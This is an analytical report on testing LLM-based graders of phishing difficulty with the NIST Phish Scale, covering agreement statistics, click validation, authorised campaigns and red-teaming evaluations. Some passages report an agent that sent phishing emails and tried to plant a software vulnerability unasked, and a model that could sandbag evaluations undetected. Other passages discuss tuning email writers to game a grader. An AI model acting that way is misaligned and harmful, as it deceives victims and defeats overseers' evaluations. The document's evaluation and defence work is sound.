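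A test of a grader's sensitivity to wording must use prompts that ask the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every model look less stable. A phishing test could have a similar flaw if it treated "Is this email suspicious?" and "Would the recipient find this email suspicious?" as equivalent. Heiding and colleagues asked one question about suspicion and another about purpose, so their results don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

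*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of language models' reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. When people checked models' answers to the same questions under 12 prompt templates, the choice of template had little effect on correctness. But that study tested models as question answerers rather than as graders. Bellibatlu and colleagues also allowed only a small, fixed set of answers, which leaves less room for scoring errors.

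The prompt's wording may matter more for the Phish Scale's four visual cues. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much models' scores varied between prompts. Gemini 2.5's variation was between 0.03 and 0.29 on text tasks but above 1.0 on every image task. A grader that reads screenshots therefore needs a separate test of how rewording the prompt changes its visual answers.

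### Checking cues against experts

The tester should compare individual cues before comparing final grades, because errors can cancel out. A grader that misses a false domain but reports a threat that isn't in the message still gets the right total.

The yardstick is how well experts agree with each other. Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for 11 manipulation techniques in fraud victims' reports. Two people trained in digital forensics independently labelled 228 of the reports. These are the kappas (agreement beyond chance) for five of the techniques and the average for all 11:

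| Technique | Between the two people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Fear | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Urgency | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Flattery or emotional connection | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Benefits that create an obligation | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **Average of all 11** | **0.68** | **0.69** |

The kappa for urgency was 0.59 for the model and only 0.65 between the two people, so a better model might not help much until someone defines urgency more clearly. However, the reports are victims' accounts rather than phishing emails, and the model only had to decide whether a technique was present, while the Phish Scale also requires counting the instances.

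Kappa is unstable for rare cues. Suppose two raters each find a cue in 10 of 228 emails. Kappa is 0.69 if they agree on seven of those emails and 0.48 if they agree on five. Wen and colleagues had fewer than 30 positive cases for each of the two techniques that people agreed on least. A test set therefore needs enough examples of every cue, which a random sample of phishing emails may not contain.

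Experts should also label the emails before they see the model's answers, because it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose one independently. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an expert reviewed a model's labels for 100 statements and confirmed 84 of them. The paper calls this review verification rather than blind annotation. The model's kappa against labels that people had assigned independently was only 0.507. The two checks used different samples and categories, so the gap doesn't measure the expert's bias.

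A grader that combines several models also needs a rule for handling their disagreements. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models generally agreed with each other less than people did, particularly on subjective categories. The paper kept only the labels that all the models agreed on. In a Phish Scale grader, that rule would remove some invented cues, but it would also drop every cue that even one model missed. The lower count could make an email seem harder to detect than it is.

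### Checking grades on 100 emails

Suppose an expert and a model each grade the same 100 phishing emails for the same audience. (They have agreed beforehand how to treat NIST's in-between grade, "moderately to least difficult".)

| Expert's grade | Model: least difficult | Model: moderately difficult | Model: very difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least difficult | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Moderately difficult | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
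| Very difficult | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | **25** | **39** | **36** | **100** |

The two agree on 20 + 25 + 24 emails, or 69%. If they assigned grades at random in the same proportions, they would agree on 33.9% (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.39 + 0.30 × 0.36). This gives:

kappa = (0.69 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) ≈ 0.53

With only 100 emails, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.67.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, although confusing "least" with "very difficult" is worse than being one grade out. Weighted kappa allows for this. With quadratic weights, an error of one grade counts as 1 and an error of two grades as 4:

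weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The model makes 29 errors of one grade, penalized 1 point each, and two errors of two grades, penalized 4 points each. The total penalty is 37, or 0.37 per email. Random grades would have an average penalty of 1.21, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.37/1.21, or about 0.69. Its match with the raw agreement of 69% is a coincidence.

None of these figures shows whether the model gives the top grade too often. The model grades 36 emails "very difficult" and the expert grades 30 that way, because the model raises 12 emails to that grade and lowers six from it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four, so 100 emails are too few to establish a bias. With 1,000 emails in the same proportions, the bias would be clear, but kappa would still be 0.53. A tester should therefore publish the whole table of grades.

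Whether an agreement of 0.53 is good enough depends on how closely two experts agree with each other on the same emails. If they reach 0.55, the model is about as good as another expert, but if they reach 0.85, it is much worse. Published agreement figures for Phish Scale grades are scarce, so testers will usually have to measure agreement between experts themselves.

Raw agreement can also mislead when it leaves out some items. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers, have a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which would explain only part of it if three labels were equally common, because 85% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much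 of the rest. In the phishing example, leaving out the emails that the expert graded "moderately difficult" would raise agreement from 69% to 73% without any improvement in the model.

### Small errors near a threshold

A grader can be almost right about an email's features and still give the wrong grade. These examples use the limits and grading table from the guide by Dawkins and Jacobs:

| Correct scores | Correct grade | Grader's error | Resulting grade |
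|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cues, alignment 16 | Moderately difficult | Misses one cue | Very difficult |
| 9 cues, alignment 16 | Moderately difficult | Scores one element a step too high | Very difficult |
| 14 cues, alignment 18 | Very difficult | Counts one cue too many | Moderately difficult |
| 12 cues, alignment 14 | Moderately difficult | Makes any one of these errors | Moderately difficult |

In the first row, alignment is Medium, so eight cues give "very difficult" and nine give "moderately difficult". In the second row, one step adds two points, which raises alignment from 16 to 18 and changes it from Medium to Strong. Scoring the training element a step too low has the same effect, because the rater subtracts that score.

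Thresholds also distort the repeat test. Suppose an email has Medium alignment, and a grader counts eight cues in 70% of runs and nine in the rest. The count never varies by more than one, but eight and nine cues get different grades, so two runs give the same grade only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Conversely, a grader that counts nine cues in one run and 14 in the next gives the same grade both times, although its counts are unreliable.

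The tester should therefore compare cue counts and alignment ratings as well as grades. When an email is within one cue or one scoring step of the boundary between two grades, the grader could report both. That would be more useful than a single grade that changes from run to run.

### Checking grades against clicks

A grader that agrees with experts may not predict how readers behave. A model could identify every deadline correctly and still misjudge how deadlines affect readers, since readers in *Engineered Persuasion* were almost evenly divided on whether urgency made a message more convincing.

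For a fair test, the grader and the experts should grade the emails before anyone sends them, and the organisation should assign the emails to staff at random. The tester can then check whether emails with higher grades get more clicks, and whether the grader or the experts predicted click rates better. If the grader disagrees with the experts but predicts clicks better, matching them more closely would make its predictions worse.

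With only ten emails, the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and click rate must reach about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, even if thousands of people receive each email. People have already judged the emails in the collection by Winokur and colleagues, so comparing a grader with those judgments is an easier first check, but a grader that does well would still need to be tested against click rates.

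### Miscounting and guessing

A model may count a cue because of a single word, even when the context doesn't support it. For example, "Your parcel will arrive within 24 hours" mentions a time but doesn't pressure the reader. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) had language models score answers to questions about images, and most of the disagreements it examined came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. In a phishing grader, keyword matching would add false cues and make an email seem easier to detect. Leniency would have the opposite effect, because the grader would miss real cues.

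Guesses about the workplace are harder to spot because they can sound sensible. They may not show up in overall percentages either. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found 14 false positives and 13 false negatives in their panel's answers, and most of these errors were about the sender's credibility. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the overall percentages, but the answers for individual emails can still be wrong.

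A tester can check whether a grader is guessing by giving it the same email with the audience description changed or removed. If the grader rates the parcel notice about the same for the goods-receiving team and the software developers, it isn't using the description. With no description, it should report that it can't rate alignment instead of returning a confident score.

### Text from the same model family

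Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which reports that language models recognise and favour their own writing. A phishing grader with this bias might overlook faults in emails written by a related model and rate them as harder to detect than they are. This matters because the models that write and grade the emails may well come from the same company.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues never let a model rate its own emails, but they didn't rule out bias between models from the same company. Gemini was on the panel that rated Gemma's emails, and Google makes both. Researchers could test for this bias by having two models from different companies each write 50 emails and grade all 100, with experts grading them too. If each model grades its own emails higher than the experts do but matches the experts on the other's, the higher grades come from the pairing of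 writer and grader rather than from one model's emails being better.

A panel of graders helps less when its members make the same errors. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between graders' errors as a separate part of reliability. Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped models by company in their main analysis, because related models share training data and methods. Two of their four claims did not hold up under that stricter analysis.

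### Other languages and familiar emails

Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. Norman and colleagues tested only English text and warn against applying their findings elsewhere. Models generally learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, so they are likely to perform worse in those languages, particularly on cues that depend on local habits. For example, a greeting without a name may look generic in one country but be normal business style in another. Tests on translated English emails would miss many of these differences, so the tester needs emails originally written in each language and experts who work in that language.

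Old public emails create a different problem, because a model may have seen them in training. Heiding and colleagues warn that this could have influenced their results on phishing and spam from 2007. The grades and click rates for the emails in the NIST exercises have also been public for years, so a model that grades those emails correctly might be repeating answers from its training data.

Public labels can also be wrong. Toth and colleagues investigated one email labelled as phishing and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A grader that correctly called it legitimate would have been marked wrong. New emails reduce the risk of memorisation, and older models cannot have seen the collection that Winokur and colleagues published in September 2026. Later models may train on it, so a tester should keep some emails private.

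### Tuning a writer against the grader

The tests so far assume that whoever wrote the emails was not trying to get a high grade. That assumption fails if a developer uses the grader's scores to train a writing model, or has a tool write many versions of an email and keep the highest-scoring one. Either method can raise scores by exploiting the grader's mistakes, without making the emails more convincing to people.

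The top score in a batch tends to be too high even if the grader's errors are random. Suppose a tool writes 100 versions of an email, and the grader's errors vary as much as the emails' real difficulty, with both following a normal curve. The highest-scoring version will usually be harder to detect than average, but it will usually also have received an error in its favor. On average, only half of its lead over the mean score reflects a real difference in difficulty.

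Systematic errors are worse because the writer can learn to exploit them repeatedly. A grader that applies the Phish Scale faithfully will raise an email with nine cues and Medium alignment to "very difficult" if the writer removes a legal disclaimer, even though most readers may never have noticed the disclaimer. Removing a deadline instead would raise the grade just as much, but it could make the email less convincing to people who saw the deadline as a sign of importance.

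Such gains may not carry over from one model to another. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, phishing adapted to the email assistant Qwen3.7-Plus fooled it far more often than it fooled Gemini or Claude. A writer tuned against one grader could similarly learn weaknesses specific to that grader.

To check whether an improvement is real, the tester needs a measure that played no part in the tuning. People who don't know which emails came first could rate samples from before and after the tuning, or the organisation could compare click rates. A grader from another company is a cheaper check, although it may share some of the first grader's errors. If only the original grader's scores rise, the writer has probably learned to satisfy that grader rather than to persuade people.

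### Correct order and correct grade

A grader can put emails in the right order without giving them the right grades. If it rated every email's alignment four points too high, the order would still be correct, but many would move into a higher category. Kappa measures whether the grades match, and a rank correlation measures whether the order does. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses kappa, rank correlation and the share of exact matches on answers with three possible labels.

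In the 100-email example, the model gets 31 grades wrong but rarely reverses the order of two emails. The expert gives the two emails different grades in 3,300 of the possible pairs. The model puts 70% of those pairs in the same order as the expert, gives both emails the same grade in 24%, and reverses the order in 5%.

A model can also grade by comparing two emails and choosing the one that is harder to detect, but its choice may depend on which email comes first. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, yet it favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time. The tester should therefore present every pair in both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the model picks a different email when the order is reversed.

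Ranking emails correctly is enough for choosing the harder of two training emails or deciding which reported phishing an analyst should read first. An error that shifts every grade equally does no harm there. The grades themselves must be correct when they have a fixed meaning, for example when an organisation adjusts click rates for difficulty, compares this year's phishing with last year's, or reviews every email graded "very difficult". In the example, a review rule based on the model's grades would select 36 emails, only 24 of which the expert graded very difficult, and would miss six others that the expert gave that grade.

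## What are automated grades good for in red teaming, and where do they mislead?

Two kinds of red team could use automated grades. One sends simulated phishing to an organisation's staff, with permission, to see how they respond, and can compare its grades with real clicks within days. The other tests how well an AI model can deceive people and whether it will comply when asked to. This second team often never sends the messages to anyone, so a wrong grade may go unnoticed.

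### Comparing campaigns and sorting reports

Organisations around the world use the Phish Scale as an extra metric in their training programmes, according to NIST. It is most obviously useful for comparing campaigns. Suppose a company's staff click 7% of easy emails and 15% of hard ones, the rates in Rozema and Davis's study. If 80% of the spring emails are easy and the rest are hard, the click rate will be 8.6%. If the autumn campaign reverses that mix, the rate will be 13.4%, even though staff are no more likely to click either kind of email. With grades, the company can keep the mix constant, or recalculate both click rates for the same mix.

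The same arithmetic makes it easy to cheat on click-rate targets. Rozema and Davis warn that an organisation aiming for a click rate of around 2% may reach it by sending easy-to-spot emails that look nothing like a sophisticated attack. Reporting the emails' grades alongside the click rate would expose this, as long as the people who have to meet the target don't also choose the grader.

Dawkins and Jacobs recommend looking for surprising results. If many people click an email graded "least difficult", they may need more or different training. But with an automated grader, the cause may just as well be a wrong grade, so someone should recheck the grade before blaming the staff.

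Grades could also help security analysts decide which reported emails to examine first. Software can grade a reported email in seconds, and an analyst who acts on an early report can remove the email from other inboxes before more people open it. In Rozema and Davis's study, half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes of the email being sent.

But the grade alone is a poor way to order the queue. At the click rates above, an easy email sent to 2,000 people would get about 140 clicks, while a hard one sent to 50 people would get seven or eight. The analyst also has to first confirm that the email is phishing, and then consider what happens after a click.

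### Permission and data protection

Most of the work in an authorised phishing campaign comes before there is anything to grade. In *Hacia el desarrollo de una herramienta de evaluación de vulnerabilidades*, an engineering thesis at the University of Concepción in Chile, Vergara Ríos (2025) designed a procedure for testing organisations with model-written spear phishing. The procedure has six phases, which are planning, data collection, writing, sending, waiting for responses and analysis, and it has no grading step. Two of the three researchers who later presented the reduced Phish Scale supervised the thesis.

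In the planning phase, the organisation and the testers agree on the aims, the number of emails per person, the timetable and who may see the data. Vergara Ríos also summarises the Chilean laws that apply:

| Law | What it requires, according to the thesis |
|---|---|
| 19.628, on private life | Explicit consent before collecting personal data; people must know which data and why |
| 21.459, on computer crime | Only necessary data; only authorised people may handle it, and they must keep it confidential |
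| 21.663, on cybersecurity | Explicit permission before entering the organisation's computer systems |
| 21.719, on data protection | A record of how the testers use the data; no reuse without consent; secure deletion afterwards |
| 19.799, on electronic documents | A valid electronic signature on any permission given digitally |

A test that breaks these rules would itself count as a cybersecurity incident. However, the table is an engineering student's reading of the law, and the thesis describes law 21.663, Chile's framework law on cybersecurity, correctly in one place but as a data protection law in another. An organisation planning a test in Chile would need its own legal advice.

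Consent makes a test less realistic. The NIST security guidance that the thesis follows recommends sending simulated phishing without warning, although staff may know that tests happen from time to time. The company in Rozema and Davis's study did roughly this, telling new employees that periodic simulations were a condition of employment. Since an employee can hardly refuse such a condition, this was notice rather than free consent. Both the company and a university ethics board reviewed the study.

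Vergara Ríos first planned to test professors in the university's engineering faculty. The vice-dean gave permission to collect information from the faculty's website, and Vergara Ríos reports collecting data on 125 professors. But getting the ethics committee's approval to send the emails would have taken longer than the project had, so the test stopped there. Under the thesis's own interpretation of law 19.628, even collecting the data required the professors' consent.

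The test moved to a university research group on AI and cybersecurity. Of its 57 members, 13 agreed to take part and filled in a form about their interests, studies and jobs. They knew to expect phishing.

### From draft to debriefing

Grading belongs after an email is written and before it is sent. Each volunteer at Concepción got three individually written emails, so a grader would have had to grade 39 emails separately.

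A person should then read every email, whatever its grade. At Concepción, some drafts included paragraphs explaining the model's reasoning, and others had broken links that someone had to repair by hand. The reviewer also has to decide whether an email is acceptable to send, which is separate from how difficult it is to detect. A message about a relative's accident might get a high grade because people would be afraid to ignore it. Rozema and Davis excluded family emergencies and similar scenarios to avoid causing distress.

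The test emails at Concepción went through ordinary mail services and their filters, which most test emails bypass. The services delayed some of the emails and may have put others in spam folders. If any went to spam, the click rate understates how convincing the emails were.

People who clicked reached a page that told them about the test and asked why they had opened the link. Afterwards, each participant was due to receive a personal report, while the institution got only general results. Finally, the testers delete the personal data, but they can keep anonymous totals for each grade, which are enough to check the grader against clicks.

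### What the Concepción results show

The 13 volunteers opened eight links in 39 emails, and the testers received seven completed questionnaires. The thesis reports that 17.95% of participants interacted with the emails, but that figure is seven questionnaires divided by 39 emails. People opened the links in 20.5% of the emails. If the seven questionnaires came from seven different people, more than half of the participants clicked at least once.

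Two of the seven answers cast doubt on Vergara Ríos's conclusion that everyone who clicked had recognised the phishing and was merely curious. Five answers mention curiosity, but one person wrote that they trusted the email because it named places where they had worked, and another found a passage about video game development convincing. The answers also don't support the statement in the report to the research group that its members are prepared for real spear phishing. Five of the seven people said that knowing about the test had made them suspicious, and a real attacker gives no warning.

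Grades might have helped to explain the clicks, because both of those answers concern how well an email fits its reader. But eight clicks are too few to show whether the grader was any good. If it had split the 39 emails about evenly into harder and easier ones, at least seven of the eight opened links would have had to be in the harder half before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even that calculation treats three emails to the same person as independent. An organisation will therefore usually need to combine results from many campaigns before relying on an automated grader.

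### The dispute over training

Most organisations run these campaigns to train people as well as to measure risk, but the evidence that training works is weak. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of their two courses on clicks (p = 0.450) or reports (p = 0.417). Trained employees both clicked slightly more often than the control group (10.5% against 9.8%) and reported slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%).

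The study makes a large benefit from training unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, because the control group had only 462 members. If we treat the printed rates as ordinary averages, the 95% interval for the difference in click rates runs from about 2 percentage points lower among trained staff to 3.5 points higher. A 2-point reduction would be about a fifth of the control group's rate, and many security chiefs would gladly accept that.

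They can also argue that training helped with the emails that matter most. The gap between hard and easy emails was 9 to 10 points smaller among trained staff than in the control group. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant. Its p-value for clicks is 0.014, which would be non-significant at a stricter threshold of 0.01 that allows for their five hypotheses. But trained and untrained staff clicked about equally often overall, so if training reduced clicks on hard emails, trained staff must have clicked more on others. Only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, so neither change is well established.

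Another reply is that an experiment with one course and one simulated email per person is weak evidence about a programme that sends simulations all year and gives feedback after every mistake. However, Rozema and Davis cite separate evidence against that kind of programme, a study by Lain and colleagues that followed more than 19,000 employees over several years and found that training did not improve security. The more favourable studies they cite are much smaller, including one of 150 students and one of 119 employees.

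Some defenders value early warnings more than lower click rates, since one quick report can protect everybody else. The results don't favour training on this measure either. Among the emails that each group both reported and clicked, a report came before any click for 67% in the control group, 75% in the group that had lectures and 29% in the group that also did exercises. These percentages rest on at most 17 templates, so they are too unstable to show that exercises do harm, and they give no evidence that exercises help.

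Dawkins and Jacobs make a more modest case for simulations. They warn that training is no cure-all and needs to be combined with technology and good procedures. Even if a simulated campaign teaches staff nothing, it can show that the finance team believes fake invoices, and the organisation can then require a second person to approve payments. Finding such weaknesses is a better reason to run simulations than the hope that staff will stop clicking, but it requires knowing how difficult the emails were to detect.

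### An early test of AI models with simulated victims

AI developers use grades for a different purpose, to find out whether a new model is better at deceiving people than an older one or a competitor's, ideally before they release it. Testing on people is slow and expensive, so having one model judge another is appealing.

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 3*, used automated grades to test Meta's Llama 3 models. A language model invented victims with jobs, interests and cultural backgrounds. The model under test then chatted with another model playing the victim, and tried to build rapport and persuade it to install malware or reveal company secrets. A language model scored 250 of these conversations for each model tested.

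Four people rated a small sample of conversations without knowing which model had produced each one. Their scale ran from 1, for repetitive and unconvincing attempts, to 5, for excellent rapport and highly convincing arguments. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but was unlikely to add more risk than other available models.

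The automated scores correlated at 0.89 with the human scores. People rated ten cases for each of five models, 50 conversations in all. If the correlation is based on all 50, its 95% interval is about 0.81 to 0.94. If it is based only on the five models' average scores, the interval is 0.04 to 0.99, which is too wide to be of much use. In either case, the automated judge could have rated every conversation a full point too high without lowering the correlation.

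The human raters judged how persuasive the attacker seemed in a conversation with a simulated victim, so their ratings don't measure whether the attacks would succeed either. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people. A model playing a victim might comply with a badly argued request because it tends to be agreeable, or resist a good one because it has learned to recognise scams.

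### Testing manipulation on 10,101 people

Later work has addressed part of this weakness by including people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It expands on results in the model's 2025 model card, the document that accompanies a release. The conversations were about public policy, investments and food supplements rather than phishing, but the study compares the number of manipulative cues a model counted with what participants did. The Meta test could not make that comparison.

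Participants stated their opinion, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in both versions of the chat, but in one they told it to use manipulative techniques and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent facts. Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

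A language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The researchers tested this judge on 499 model responses, using 5,401 labels from crowd workers and more from experts. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model had only been given a goal.

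| Topic | Chatting with the model or reading the cards | Told to manipulate or only given a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of chat had more effect on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investments | Both kinds of chat had more effect on three of four measures | Instructed manipulation was better at strengthening an existing opinion |
| Supplements | Mixed: the goal-only chat was worse than the cards at strengthening an opinion | Instructed manipulation was better at reversing an opinion |

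The policy results are the most relevant to grading because they are the only ones for which the researchers counted cues. The model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many responses when told to, but this made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. A developer who saw only the cue counts might have expected the model to be much more effective at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a model tries to manipulate separately from how well it succeeds.

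The researchers also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative cues more often in those than with real people. They attribute this to differences in how simulated and real participants behave. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a grader that predicts reactions well in Britain may need separate testing in India.

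### What developers and institutes report in 2026

A developer's main risk ratings may not cover phishing separately. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. All three GPT-5.6 models have a High rating in cybersecurity, but a model could get that rating for finding software flaws without being especially good at deceiving people. A reader who wants to know about phishing needs a separate result and needs to know which judge and rubric produced it.

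Grading messages doesn't measure whether an agent will send phishing emails without being asked, a problem government testers have encountered. *Anthropic's Mythos Test Raises New Concerns About Social Engineering* (Grant, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos model with its safeguards removed and open access to the internet. *Next Alert* (blue News, 2026) reports that the agent tried to plant a vulnerability in publicly available software and sent phishing emails to people. It did this to complete a test task, though nobody had asked it to do either.

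An assessor could grade those emails, but the agent's choice to send them is the more worrying finding, and a grade for its writing would not have predicted that choice.

### Tracking progress over time

Comparisons between years need a fixed reference. The security company Hoxhunt has repeatedly compared AI-written spear phishing with emails by its human red team. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, AI was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023, but by 2025 it had improved by 55% and was more effective than they were.

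The size of the lead depends on what the 55% means. If AI started at 69% of the human level and improved by 55% of that, it reached 107% of the human level. If it gained 55 percentage points, it reached 124%. The comparison assumes the human team stayed equally good. Hoxhunt also sells protection against phishing, so it benefits from alarming results. Still, repeating a direct comparison is a better design than comparing click rates from unrelated studies.

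An automated grader could provide a similar series at low cost, as long as any new grader also regrades the old messages. Once nearly every model's emails get the top grade, testers would need another measure, such as pairwise comparisons or clicks.

### Willingness and ability

A model that refuses to write phishing may still be able to write it. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests. Model A refuses 80 and writes 20 emails that score 70 out of 100 on average. Model B writes all 100, with an average score of 50. If the testers count refusals as zero, A averages 14 and looks much less dangerous than B. If they leave refusals out, A averages 70 and looks more dangerous.

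Both scores are useful. The low one describes what a person would get without trying to get around the refusals, while the high one is closer to what an attacker could get after finding a way around them. The high score may still be too high or too low, because the 20 requests that A accepted may have been the mildest. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing versions of Llama 3 without safety training. Developers can do this with their own models, but outside testers usually need the developer's help.

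Models may also hold back without refusing. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score is now weaker evidence of low ability than it was in 2024, though this finding doesn't mean the model underperforms when asked to write phishing. Since September, the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has also included a caution that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

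### What a message grade leaves out

A grade covers only the message, but an attacker also has to find a target, learn something about them, get the message delivered and often keep a conversation going. In the experiment with volunteers, Heiding and colleagues assessed their tool's research separately from its emails, and judged 88% of the profiles accurate. Two models could write equally good emails from the same profile even if only one could find the right person online, and testers who supply the profile will miss that difference.

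Conversations are also hard to grade, because a mediocre first message may be part of a good plan. An attacker might begin with a harmless question and make no request until the third reply. If each email is graded alone, the first might look too irrelevant to be dangerous, and the last would seem strange without the earlier messages. To cover this kind of attack, testers have to judge the whole conversation, as Wan and colleagues did.

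A grade also isn't a probability of harm. A moderately difficult email that asks the accounts department to change a supplier's bank details could cost far more than a very difficult one that leads to a fake newsletter. For an AI model, the harm also depends on how many criminals would use it and what they would use otherwise. Meta addressed the last point when it concluded that Llama 3 was no riskier than its rivals. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the competition, all the models can become steadily better at phishing without any failing the comparison.

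### A grader in an attacker's hands

A tool that picks out the most convincing email for a training campaign can do the same for a criminal. The benefit to the criminal depends on the grader's accuracy. Suppose an attacker's drafts would average a 10% click rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those rates. If the rates and scores follow a normal curve, sending the top-scoring email out of ten would raise the expected click rate to about 14%. With a perfect grader, it would be nearly 18%.

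Criminals who send bulk phishing have less need for an automated grader, since they can send several versions and see which gets the most clicks. It would be more useful to someone attacking a handful of people at one company, because the attacker can't experiment without alerting them. But the attacker usually knows less about the recipients' work than the company does, so the grades would be less reliable than the company's own.

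Defenders have better information than attackers, including the results of past campaigns, and can use it to correct the grader. They can also grade phishing that has already arrived, when the grade can't help the attacker improve the email. These advantages favour using graders in defence. Keeping the method secret would achieve little, because the Phish Scale is public and anyone can ask a language model to apply it.

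The company's own data needs much stricter protection. A file that lists each department's working habits, the stories its staff have believed and the resulting click rates would show an attacker what to send and to whom. An organisation that runs a grader should limit who can query it, log the queries, and store the audience descriptions and campaign results as carefully as passwords.
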